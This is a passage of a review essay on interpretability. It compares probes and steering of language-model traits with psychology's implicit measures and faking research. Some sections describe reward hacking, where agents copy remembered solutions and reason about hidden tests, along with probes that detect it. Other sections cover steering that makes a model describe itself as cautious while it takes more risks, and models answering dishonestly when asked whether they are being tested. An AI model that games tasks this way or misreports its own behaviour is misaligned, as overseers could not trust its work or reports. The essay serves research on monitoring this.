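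Ghosh removed the truth directions, and the persona's effect fell by only 0% to 13%. If the persona worked by changing what the model represents as true, and the model answered accordingly, this should have removed most of the effect. Suppose a model accepts 5% of the falsehoods normally and 65% as the scholar, a difference of 60 percentage points. A 13% reduction in that difference is about 8 points, so the model would still accept about 57%.

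Ghosh also fitted a truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. Its scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, far more strongly than IAT scores correlate with almost any behavior. Yet the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. Ghosh concludes that most of the effect comes from some other feature that the persona changes at the answer position. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences.

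Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The models might represent truth in a more complicated way that survives removing these directions. But it is hard to argue that the models' answers depend mainly on the directions the probes use. Without the intervention, a correlation of 0.94 would have looked like excellent evidence that they do.

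Like the scar that Forscher and colleagues describe, the probe's reading changes along with the answer but contributes little to it. Such a measure can still be useful for prediction. Forscher and colleagues give the example of life expectancy, which helps to predict other things about a population without causing them. A developer could use a truth probe to predict when a model playing a character will say something false, but steering the model along the truth direction might do little to make it more honest.

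### Patterns that look like reasoning

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in latent reasoning models, which do some of their reasoning by feeding activations back in as the next input instead of writing words. Each set of activations is called a latent thought. Earlier researchers had reported that one such model, Coconut, seemed to search several routes through a network of linked concepts at once and then narrow them down. Another, CODI, seemed to store the intermediate results of arithmetic problems.

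Aswal and colleagues compared these models with controls. Pause-as-thought went through the same training stages as Coconut but used fixed, learned tokens in place of the fed-back activations. It showed the same search-like pattern, so the pattern can't be evidence that the feedback makes the model search. The researchers also trained a version of Coconut with its training stages partly shuffled. They then removed the latent thoughts from all four models and measured how often each answered correctly:

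| Model | Route-finding | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, shuffled training | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut did just as well on the route-finding task without its thoughts, even though they seemed to show a search. On arithmetic, its accuracy fell sharply without them. The version with shuffled training did better at arithmetic without its thoughts, so a component can affect a model's answers by making them worse.

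The study also shows why controls matter. Aswal and colleagues found the directions within each thought to which the model's errors were most sensitive, and removed them or multiplied them by up to 100. They did the same with an equal number of random directions. In arithmetic, removing the sensitive directions reduced accuracy, while removing random ones had no effect. But amplifying random directions changed the answers about as often as amplifying sensitive ones. Without this comparison, a researcher might have thought that the changes from amplification were specific to the sensitive directions.

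On the route-finding task, removing the sensitive directions didn't hurt Coconut's performance, but strongly amplifying them changed its answers significantly more often than amplifying random directions did. The sensitive directions could therefore change answers that didn't normally depend on them, so a successful steering experiment can't replace an ablation.

### Pushing a model outside its normal range

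Interventions can mislead by putting a model in a state it would never reach on its own. Steering at a strength of 10 would raise the warmth readout in the example from 3.8 to 13.8, more than twice the average for answers the researcher had told the model to make warm. The researcher might then learn little about ordinary warmth from the reply.

Even swapping normal values between two runs can create an abnormal combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's normal activations all lie within 5 units of the origin. The points (5, 0) and (0, 5) are both normal, but combining the first number of (5, 0) with the second number of (0, 5) gives (5, 5), which is about 7.1 units away. Grant and colleagues found shifts away from the normal range with three common methods,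 including one that adds the difference between two averages. These shifts are harmless if they don't affect the later layers, but they can activate pathways that are never active on normal text.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this danger by planting such pathways in four language models. One task used phrases like "The king from Paris said that", which the model should continue with "he". The planted pathways stayed inactive on every test sentence, so the models behaved normally. They then intervened to make the models switch between "he" and "she", and checked whether each successful switch disappeared when they turned off the planted pathways.

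One method automatically searched for a direction that would switch the model's answer. When the planted pathways were visible as unusual activity in individual units, 81% to 100% of the method's successes on this task depended mainly on those pathways, which the model never used on normal sentences. Building a trait direction by subtracting averages involves less searching, but a researcher who tries many layers and strengths until the model's behaviour changes could similarly end up relying on a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

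Checking that the changed activations still look normal isn't enough. Liu and Chen found that on the "he" and "she" task, successes through planted pathways tended to be closer to normal activations than other successes were. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a check of this kind, in which the activations kept almost the same direction after each intervention and their length changed by no more than about 10%, both within the normal variation between texts. The paper's better evidence is that the activations moved about equally far from normal at different token positions, but the intervention had its effect only at a particular position, which general disruption wouldn't easily explain.

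The problem may be uncommon in ordinary models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in individual units. But in an unmodified Qwen model, about 30% did in one set of tests, which excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal from the search. The true rates could be higher because the detection method was unreliable when each unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal.

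### When other components compensate

Ablation can also miss a real cause. If a model has two ways to reach an answer, removing one may have no visible effect because the other still works. Aswal and colleagues raise this possibility for the route-finding task, where the models might have used their latent thoughts when these were available and something else when they weren't.

To test this, the researchers took activations from a run on one problem and inserted them into a run on another, to see whether the model would then give the first problem's answer. On the route-finding task, activations from the prompt did this well, but those from the latent thoughts had no effect. In arithmetic, inserting all the thoughts together restored much of the original behaviour in Coconut and CODI. So compensation is probably not the main reason the route-finding models did well without their thoughts.

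Compensation could also make Ghosh's figures too low. If later layers can compute what the scholar would believe from the earlier text, they might rebuild the truth signal after a researcher removes it. A researcher can check for this by fitting a new probe after the removal. If the new probe can still separate the statements the scholar accepts as true from the rest, the ablation was incomplete, and a small effect is weak evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the truth signal.

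### One direction with several uses, and several directions with one effect

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a small Llama model that makes the word "John" more likely, both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Suppose a researcher studied only religious texts and found that switching the neuron off made the correct answer less likely. The researcher might call it a Bible neuron, which would be the wrong name even though the causal result was right.

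Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for research on a single text. But removing a trait from a model requires considering every text the model may process, because a direction that contributes to cruel behaviour in one conversation might be needed to recognise cruelty in another.

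The opposite problem is that several directions can produce the same effect. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Liu and Chen found something similar in an unmodified Pythia model. They barred their search from using a direction that an earlier search had found and the direction in which the activations varied most. The search still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes relied on unusual activity in individual units.

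Two directions can affect behaviour equally and still give quite different readouts. Suppose a model's friendliness depends on the sum of its two activations. Steering by the same amount along (1, 0) or (0, 1) then increases friendliness equally, although the two directions are at right angles. For an answer with activations (5, 1), the readout is 5 along the first direction and 1 along the second. Two research groups could each find one of these directions, show by experiment that it causes friendliness, and disagree about how friendly the model is.

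### Does the direction have the right name?

Experiments on introspection show that an effect can be hard to interpret even when researchers know exactly what they changed. Researchers add the direction for a concept to a model's activations and test whether the model can report the concept. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated existing experiments of this kind on a wide range of models. Shiller concluded that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection and generally weaken the case for it, though no definitive conclusion is possible yet.

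Steering and ablation can show that a direction affects a model's behavior without showing which trait the direction represents. Suppose adding an "extraversion" direction makes a model recommend parties, and removing it makes the model recommend quiet evenings. Suppose also that random directions have neither effect and that the activations stay within their normal range. These results would be good evidence that the direction affects the model's recommendations, but they wouldn't rule out that it represents cheerfulness, since a cheerful model might recommend parties too.

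To tell whether the direction stands for sociability or cheerfulness, the researcher needs situations in which the two would lead to different behaviour, such as advice to someone who is grieving. More steering on the same prompts won't separate them. Adding a sociability direction should make the model more likely to suggest spending time with friends, without making its tone more cheerful, while a cheerfulness direction should change the tone even when the model recommends staying at home.

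He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that, in both brains and artificial networks, studies of circuits can establish what causes a behaviour, but a fuller understanding also requires careful analysis of the behaviour and of how the system represents it. An intervention can show whether a vector affects the answers in the situations tested. Calling that vector "extraversion" is justified only if the model's behaviour changes in the ways that extraversion would predict, including in situations the researcher didn't use to find the vector.

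## Does a trait readout predict what the model does?

A readout can be useful if it predicts behaviour, even when it is unclear which trait it measures. A bank that wants an AI agent to manage investments may not care whether a direction represents caution or modesty, as long as agents with high scores make fewer reckless bets. Psychologists likewise hoped that indirect measures would predict behaviour, and they have been testing this for more than twenty years.

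### How well IAT scores predict behaviour

People often act against the attitudes they report, as when a smoker says that smoking is bad but keeps smoking. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues, 2019) cites one review in which self-reported attitudes rarely correlated with behaviour above .30, and another in which the average correlation was .38. Researchers hoped that tests of fast responses, which people can barely control, would capture the impulses that questionnaires miss.

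In the first large meta-analysis, *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), Greenwald and three colleagues combined 122 research reports covering 14,900 participants. IAT scores had an average correlation of .274 with behaviour, judgments and physiological reactions. Self-reports did better overall (.361), but worse on sensitive topics. For Black–white race relations, the correlation was .236 for the IAT and .117 for self-reports. This was close to what the IAT's inventors had hoped for, since self-reports did worst where people had most reason to hide their attitudes.

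*Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) reported a lower figure for Black–white relations, .148, and concluded that "the IAT provides little insight into who will discriminate against whom". Much of the difference came from which correlations were included. Oswald and colleagues accepted any behaviour that arguably measured discrimination, which brought in 33 correlations between race IATs and how people treated or judged white people, averaging about zero. *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015) applied the 2009 rules to the same data and got .204.

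The correlations near zero are informative, and leaving them out makes the IAT look better. A race IAT score depends as much on a person's feelings about white people as on their feelings about Black people, so it should have some relation to how they treat white people. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek acknowledge that researchers had no strong theoretical reason to expect no relation.

The largest of the three meta-analyses, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018), combined 217 reports with 36,071 participants and covered many social groups. The results varied so much that the correlation between the test and behaviour in a new study could be expected to fall anywhere between −.14 and .32. Kurdi and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of measure adds to the other in predicting behaviour. After correction for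 measurement error, the standardized coefficient was .14 for indirect measures and .11 for self-reports. A coefficient of .14 accounts for no more than about 2% of the differences in people's behaviour.

Even that estimate is uncertain. Only a fifth of the studies reported the reliability of their indirect measure, so Kurdi and colleagues had to fill in plausible values for the rest. The typical study had 40 participants, too few to detect a correlation below .43 reliably. Meissner and colleagues call the added prediction negligible, while Kurdi and colleagues find it remarkable that indirect measures did as well as self-reports. Both descriptions fit the results, since the IAT did not close the gap between stated attitudes and behaviour, but questionnaires in this area were hardly better at predicting behaviour.

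### Small effects and closer matches

Defenders of the IAT reply that a small correlation can matter a lot if it applies to many people, or to the same person many times. Suppose members of one group get through each encounter with an official unharmed 99% of the time, and members of another group 98% of the time. For a single encounter, the correlation between group and outcome is only about .04. After 25 encounters, 0.99²⁵ ≈ 78% of the first group and 0.98²⁵ ≈ 60% of the second are still unharmed.

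Greenwald and colleagues also give a hypothetical example based on police stops in New York. If IAT scores correlated at .148 with officers' tendency to stop Black people more often, the gap between stops of Black and white people would be about 10,000 a year smaller if every officer scored one standard deviation below the average than if every officer scored one above it. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't follow that lowering officers' scores would prevent those stops, and the experiments that tried to change people's scores give little reason to expect it.

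The same article warns against using the IAT to identify people likely to discriminate. Even with a correlation of .30, only about 62% of people in the top half on the test would also be in the top half for discriminatory behaviour, compared with 50% by chance. Similarly, a weak readout might help developers compare two versions of a language model over millions of conversations, but it would be a poor basis for stopping any particular conversation.

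Prediction also seems to improve when the test and the behaviour match. In Kurdi and colleagues' data, the average correlation was .37 in 13 samples that met five conditions, including that the researchers had set out to study the link with behaviour and had measured how people treated one group compared with another, as the IAT does. In six samples that did poorly on these conditions, the average was .02. Both averages come from few samples, and one condition, how closely the test's content corresponded to the behaviour, may be less important than it looks. Ratings of correspondence predicted the size of the correlation when the raters knew the studies' results, but not when they came from another rater who didn't know the results.

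Meissner and colleagues give several reasons why a match should help. Most IATs measure liking rather than wanting, and someone who has just finished a large dessert may like cake as much as ever but not want any more. Behaviour also happens in a particular setting, such as work or a date, while a typical IAT asks people to sort faces or words without any setting. Finally, an IAT score mixes associations with other processes. In one study, participants watched a video with chocolate within reach. Their ordinary IAT scores were unrelated to how much they ate, but an estimate of the associations alone, from a mathematical model of their errors, predicted it.

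### Do models do what they say?

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models' self-reports, rather than activation readouts, predict their behaviour. The study gave 12 models questionnaires about self-regulation and the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), then tested them for risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that studies of people would suggest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

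Instructions to play a character also changed models' self-reports more than their behavior. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, their self-reported agreeableness rose sharply (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but their sycophancy barely changed (0.03). The largest Qwen model was an exception to the general pattern, with 82% of the links between its self-reported traits and behavior going in the same direction as in humans.

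The Big Five may be the wrong questionnaire for predicting what a model does. Broad traits predict particular acts weakly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the Big Five with questions about specific intentions. A Big Five item might ask whether the model sees itself as cautious, while an intention item asks whether it intends to flip cards carefully in a particular card game. The study tested 11 models on four tasks and varied the sampling settings and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), so the correlations show whether a model's self-reports and behaviour vary together across these settings.

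When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour at .40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. That is within the usual range for correlations between people's intentions and their behaviour. The strongest Big Five correlations were .06 to .07. On the fourth task, a written version of the IAT, the correlation was −.59. A model gave more stereotyped answers in settings where it expressed a stronger intention to sort without bias.

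Much of the agreement disappeared when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from .47 to −.07, while for honesty it fell only from .67 to .53. Two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive correlation overall. The correlation across separate conversations is the one that matters to a developer who uses a questionnaire to predict how a model will treat its next customer.

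### The same push, tested on words and on choices

These studies compare only a model's inputs and outputs, so they can't explain why self-reports and behaviour differ. Both might depend on the same thing inside the model, with the questionnaire and the task putting the model in different states. Or they might depend on different things. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They steered a model with the same direction, at the same strength, while it filled in a questionnaire and, separately, while it made a risky decision.

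Kocielnik and colleagues used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families. The Columbia Card Task has 32 face-down cards. Most earn points, but turning over one of a known number of loss cards brings a large penalty and ends the round. The model says in advance how many cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, it says how many times it would pump a balloon that earns money with each pump but may burst. The researchers read the probability of every possible answer directly rather than sampling answers. Their risk-taking score compares the probability of choosing more than half the maximum with the probability of choosing half or less.

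One questionnaire was a 44-item Big Five inventory that never mentions risk. The researchers combined its scales into the profile typical of people who take risks: high openness and extraversion, and low scores on the other three traits. The other questionnaire, DOSPERT, asks how likely the respondent is to do each of 30 risky activities, including gambling.

The researchers built directions in nine ways, which fall into four families. Two methods used instructions for the task, three used descriptions of a risk-taking person, two used Big Five descriptions, and two used no text about risk. For the last two, the researchers showed the model many card rounds with different stakes. One method subtracted the model's average activations when it chose few cards from its average activations when it chose many, and the other fitted a probe instead.

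As a control, the researchers steered each model with eight random directions. They expressed every effect in standard deviations of the random directions' effects, and counted a direction as successful only if it beat the random average by more than 3.5. These were the median effects:

| Source of the direction | Example | Risk tasks | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
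| The model's own choices | No text | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | "seeks thrills and adventure" | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five descriptions | "outgoing, energetic, sociable" | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Across four models and two questionnaires, the directions from the five methods based on describing a person succeeded in 31 of 40 combinations. On the two risk tasks, the same directions succeeded in none of 40, even at up to eight times the usual strength. The model went on choosing about as many cards as before, although the questionnaire results alone would suggest that these directions make it more of a risk-taker.

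Directions derived from the model's own choices succeeded in all 16 combinations on the risk tasks but had little effect on the questionnaires. They kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers applied them to the other risk task. A direction that made a model turn many more cards hardly affected how often the model pumped a balloon, so it is hard to call this a direction for risk-taking.

This may be because the model chooses many cards in rounds with few loss cards or a small penalty. Subtracting activations in rounds where it chose few cards from those where it chose many could then produce a direction for "this round is safe" rather than for willingness to take risks. To separate the two, researchers could compare activations from identical rounds in which the model chose differently, for example because of its system prompt.

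The transfer figure is also less certain than the others because the balloon task worked poorly. The models rarely answered it with a bare number, so valid answers together received only about 4% of the probability. Even in people, risk-taking may not be a single trait. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study in which risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but behavioural tasks correlated only weakly with each other and with the questionnaires.

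### Did the instructions teach risk or large numbers?

Only the task instructions seemed to affect both words and choices. But following an instruction to "flip as many cards as possible" also means giving a large number, and a direction that just makes large numbers more likely would raise the score on either task.

The researchers built 12 directions for such shortcuts, including task wording, quantities and answer format, and subtracted them from the steering direction before using it. After this, the instruction directions kept 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% interval 18% to 47%) and no longer beat the control at any steering strength. Most of the loss came from removing the quantity directions.

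Removing quantities may also remove some of the trait, because taking risks in this game means turning over many cards. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the cues may be part of the intended behaviour. But directions from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect after the same subtraction, so some of what makes a model turn more cards remains. A better test would reverse the numbers by asking how many of the 32 cards the model would leave face down. A direction for risk should then lower the answer, and a direction for large numbers should raise it.

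### Making a model say one thing and do another

The directions that changed self-reports were nearly at right angles to those that changed behaviour. Suppose, for example, that (1, 0) makes a model choose more cards and (0, 1) makes it describe itself as bolder. Adding them in equal parts gives (0.71, 0.71), which should do both. Reversing the second part gives (0.71, −0.71), which should make the model choose more cards but describe itself as more cautious.

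Kocielnik and colleagues found roughly this in all four models. When they combined a direction for behaviour with one for self-report, behaviour and self-report moved together in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report direction, behaviour and self-report moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, ranging from 69% to 89% across the models. Resistance to this separation was greatest in Ministral and absent in Qwen. It was greater when the behaviour direction alone also shifted self-report, so behaviour and self-report are weakly connected.

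A model that says it is cautious may therefore be taking more risks than before. An experimenter with access to the activations produced this state, and the result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it too. Kocielnik and colleagues mention evidence that training can have the opposite effect, since models trained to make risky choices sometimes begin to describe themselves as risk-seeking. The experiments also cover only one trait, in fairly small models that made single decisions.

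The researchers got "none of 40" by pushing the activations and looking for a change, not by recording a readout and checking whether it forecast the model's next choice. Like Ghosh's truth probes, a direction built from descriptions of risk-takers might predict the model's choices without causing them. But such a prediction would depend on another factor that affects both the readout and the choice, and it could fail if that factor changed.

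### When two measures share a method

Two measures can correlate because they use the same method, even if they measure unrelated things. Psychologists call this common-method variance. Suppose one questionnaire measures bravery and another measures tidiness, and the two traits are unrelated. Some people tend to agree with any statement. If this habit accounts for one quarter of the variance in each score and the trait accounts for the rest, the two scores will correlate at .25, which a researcher might mistake for a relationship between bravery and tidiness.

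Common-method variance also complicates the evidence from human studies. According to Kurdi and colleagues, self-report measures often used procedures similar to those of the behaviour measures, which should have raised the correlations between them. Meissner and colleagues add that many studies of "behaviour" asked people what they had done or intended to do. In one example, participants said they were more than willing to donate money but gave almost nothing when they had the chance. A questionnaire would probably predict the stated intention better than the donation. The IAT has method variance too, since IATs on unrelated subjects often correlate.

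A trait direction and a questionnaire can share a method in much the same way, since both can use sentences about what someone is like. Kocielnik and colleagues built one of the risk directions using sentences such as "Act as if you're someone who seeks thrills and adventure". In a questionnaire, the model rates how well descriptions of a person fit it. The direction may therefore represent something like "the text describes a bold person", which would change how the model rates such descriptions without changing how many cards it turns.

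Overlapping words don't fully explain the effect on self-reports. The directions that affected self-reports kept about 65% of their effect after the researchers removed the 12 shortcuts, which included a tendency to endorse items from the questionnaires. The Big Five descriptions also never mentioned risk. But only 7% of the effect was left when the researchers removed everything that the risk descriptions shared with the other families that affected self-reports, so the effect came mostly from something the families had in common. Common-method variance explains both this overlap and the lack of effect on the risk tasks better than a general trait of boldness, which should have had some effect on those tasks.

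The researchers also took activations from neutral text for most of the descriptions, but from the moment of decision for the instructions and choices. This might have given the instructions and choices an advantage on the tasks. However, the pattern was similar when the researchers gave the models the same descriptions and instructions as ordinary prompts, so where they took the activations is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference.

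Directions derived from the model's own choices also transferred poorly. They worked on card decisions, which they were derived from, but had almost no effect on balloon decisions. It helps if a test and a behaviour share the same subject and situation, but if they also share the same format, a high correlation between them may not extend to anything else. A developer who wants to predict financial recklessness should therefore keep the subject, money, the same and vary the format, for example by testing whether a readout built from investment advice predicts actual trades.

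### Where the labels come from

Some readouts do predict behaviour. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) reviews probes that predict whether a model will refuse a request, make something up or get the answer right, and notes that they all concern the current run. A probe may therefore predict a refusal accurately without measuring any lasting trait.

The interpretability company Goodfire built probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, for example by copying a remembered solution. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on which of three open models and three benchmarks were used. Goodfire found a direction by subtracting average activations on simple, artificial code examples. The probes caught cases that another language model missed when it read the agent's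 written reasoning, and they worked well outside their training data.

This is a better record than the risk descriptions had, even though the training examples were artificial in both cases. One likely reason is that Goodfire trained on code, which the agents also write, rather than on descriptions of someone who likes to cheat. The comparison with a text monitor is also valuable because it parallels psychologists' question of whether the IAT adds anything to a questionnaire.

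There are still reasons for caution. Goodfire counts recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests among the signs of reward hacking, so a probe can succeed by detecting these thoughts, whether or not the model goes on to cheat. The direction also responded strongly to web pages about computers designed to do well on speed tests, so an agent that is merely discussing cheating might trigger the probe. And where 96% of runs involve hacking, a monitor that flagged every run would be right 96% of the time. It is more informative to measure how often the probe flags honest runs, especially those in which the agent notices a way to cheat and decides against it.

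Other researchers have a language model label the answers. *The Assistant Axis* used this method to check that models had acted out each trait as instructed. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) built directions for 53 traits in two models and found that some traits appeared in ordinary answers and others only after steering. A researcher who has a direction for a trait therefore still needs to check whether the trait appears in the model's ordinary answers.

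*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) comes closer to real prediction. The researchers trained probes on activations from actual answers, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had labelled for behaviours such as deception. A separate system then forecast the answer's activations from the prompt alone, and the researchers applied the probes to that forecast. On new prompts, the probes kept some ability to predict behaviour before the model began its answer. The researchers also compared this method with a probe applied directly to the prompt's activations, which tests whether the forecast adds anything. However, a judge given only an answer can label only what shows in the text, so a probe trained on those labels may miss a deception that the judge missed.

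A probe trained on accurate labels can still fail to predict what a model does if the labels describe something other than the model's behavior. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model's activations to detect whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The probe was right on 89.8% of 1,200 balanced trials. The model, asked the same question, answered yes every time and so was right on exactly half. The probe's readout was therefore useless for predicting the model's answer, even though it was a good guide to whether the argument was valid.

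The best label for a trait would be how often a model does something over many runs. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* gets such labels by rerunning the model many times, then trains a forecaster to estimate the same frequencies from a single run. Researchers could test a risk readout similarly. They would record it while the model discusses an investment, count how often the model makes a reckless trade over a hundred later runs, and check whether the readout predicts that frequency better than the model's self-report and the text of the discussion.

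## Does measuring a model change what is measured?

To compare a risk readout with a self-report, a researcher has to ask the model how cautious it is, and the question may affect the trades that follow. Psychologists have the same problem with people, since someone who has just said they never gamble may bet less that afternoon. Indirect measures are also open to reactivity, because people get better at a test with practice, often work out what it is about, and can try to control the result.

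### How people react to the IAT

According to Greenwald and colleagues, a person's first IAT gives a more extreme score, on average, than later ones. Nobody fully understands why, but beginners may be especially slow in the pairing they find harder, so practice would shrink the gap between the two pairings. If a researcher tests people, shows them a film about prejudice and tests them again, the researcher could mistake an effect of practice for an effect of the film. Greenwald and colleagues recommend adding a group that takes both tests without seeing the film, or giving everyone a practice IAT first. They also cite evidence that the experimenter's race affects scores on race IATs.

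People can also fake the test. *IAT faking indices revisited* (Röhner, Holden and Schütz, 2022) analysed data from 750 people, nearly all of them students, who took an extraversion IAT twice. Words such as "me" shared a key with words such as "talkative" in one part of the test and with words such as "shy" in the other. Everyone took the first test normally. Before the second, the researchers asked one group to imagine that they were unemployed and had to seem extraverted to get an attractive job. They asked another group to imagine that they had to seem introverted to avoid an unattractive job, which they couldn't turn down without risking their benefits. The researchers didn't tell either group how to fake the test. A control group took the second test normally.

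The group faking extraversion raised its average D from 0.19 to 0.50. The group faking introversion finished at −0.20, while the control group averaged 0.21 on both tests. The two faking groups finished 0.70 apart, about 1.7 times the standard deviation of scores on the first test. The control group's results suggest that practice doesn't always shift the average.

Faking made the scores less informative. The correlation between the IAT and a questionnaire, which participants also faked, fell from .39 to .17 among people faking extraversion and from .22 to .01 among those faking introversion. But the IAT's internal consistency was .82 in the group faking extraversion, slightly higher than before, so a faked test can look as reliable as one taken honestly.

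Most fakers slowed down in the pairing that would otherwise have given them the wrong score. When a random person faking introversion was compared with a random control participant, the faker had slowed down more in that pairing 84% of the time (chance would be 50%). For extraversion the figure was 70%. But this check needs an earlier test taken honestly, which an employer wouldn't have. An index that needs only one sitting did no better than chance, although *The autobiographical IAT* reports more success with a similar method on an IAT for detecting memories.

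Everyone that Röhner and colleagues studied had already taken the test once, which probably helped them fake it. *The Effect of Implicitly Incentivized Faking on Explicit and Implicit Measures* describes faking as almost impossible on the first attempt, but easier with repetition or instruction. Many first-time participants in a mock-crime study managed to appear innocent, but only after the researchers had taught them when to slow down. Questionnaires seem easier to fake. *Lying on the Dissection Table* reports more evidence of faking on self-reports than on IATs, probably because it is easier to understand a question than to work out how a sorting task converts speed into a score.

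### Measuring without asking

A readout can avoid practice effects and faking of this kind. A researcher can save a model's activations while it does its ordinary work and calculate the scores later. Saving the activations doesn't change them, and nothing in the model's input shows that anyone is measuring it.

If researchers do want to ask a question, they can copy the conversation after, say, the fifth turn, add the question to the copy, record the answer and discard the copy. The original then continues as if nobody had asked. They can also put six different questions to six copies, so that no question affects the answer to another. Psychologists can only compare people who answered a question with other people who never saw it.

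Asking a question in a branch of the conversation leaves the original unchanged, but the question can still affect the answer because the model reads it before responding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss this problem using the example of asking a model whether a conversation was a test. The question may lead the model to combine clues that it hadn't combined when it wrote its earlier replies, and the model may also answer dishonestly. The researchers think a description of a single activation is less prone to both problems.

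A question can't affect a readout taken from an earlier reply, because in the language models discussed here, the activations for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it.

### Asking a model how happy it is

Martorell and Bianchi used branching to find out how much a question changes a readout. They tested eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. The topics ranged from sourdough baking to a rough performance review.

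After every reply, the researchers made copies of the conversation and asked the model in each copy to rate one state (how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was) from 0 to 9. They averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, so a 70% probability of 5 and a 30% probability of 6 produced a rating of 5.3.

They took readouts at several points, including these three:

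| Name | Where they read the probe | What the user had just written |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Average over the model's ordinary reply | An ordinary message |
| Post | Start of the answer to the rating question | The rating question |
| Next | Start of the following ordinary reply | An ordinary message |

Post and Next are at the same position in a message, so comparing them shows the effect of replacing the user's next message with a question. The median difference was 3.1 standard deviations. Very little of what the probe measured in ordinary conversation remained after the question. The correlation between Post and Next was only .12, compared with a median of .50 between scores at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies.

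A question about how long the last reply had been also moved the scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, though it doesn't mention any feeling, so the shift after the happiness question doesn't show that asking about happiness disturbs it. Both questions required the model to write only a number, a big change from chatting about bread, and this change of task probably matters more than the subject of the question. The probes may also work less well at this point, since the researchers built them from ordinary written answers. To separate these explanations, researchers could have the simulated user ask for a number as part of the conversation, such as how many eggs a recipe needs, and see whether the score moves as far.

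The ratings were only weakly related to the readout before the question. Of the 32 combinations of model and state, 13 showed a significant positive association between the rating and the Prior score, and in those the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in the ratings (a correlation of roughly .14). With the Post score, the association was positive and significant in 19 combinations, and the probe explained 13.6% (a correlation of roughly .37). On average, the models' ratings of their happiness, interest and focus also rose over the ten turns while the matching probe scores fell.

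Even 13.6% may be too high. The Post score comes from the same forward pass that produces the rating, so Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to give. A high score could then reflect an upcoming answer of 8 rather than a happy state in the model.

There is some evidence that the models use the probed directions to produce their ratings. When the researchers steered a model along the matching direction, its rating changed as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. They also tested 20 random directions in the two smallest Llama models, where the trait direction had a larger effect than every random one in only four of the eight combinations.

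The ratings weren't specific to the state in question. The rating was more strongly associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in only nine of the 32 combinations, and picking a probe at random would give eight. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, happiness ratings had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the happiness probe. A more sensitive test found a slightly stronger association with the matching probe.

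The models' self-ratings weren't very specific to the model. In further copies of each conversation, the researchers asked how happy "the assistant" and the user each seemed, and asked the same about the other states. If a model's self-ratings described the model itself, they should agree much better with its ratings of the assistant than with its ratings of the user. The associations were 0.31 to 0.44 for the assistant and 0.27 to 0.38 for the user, and for focus the association was stronger for the user. When a model rates its own happiness, it may mostly be describing the mood of the conversation.

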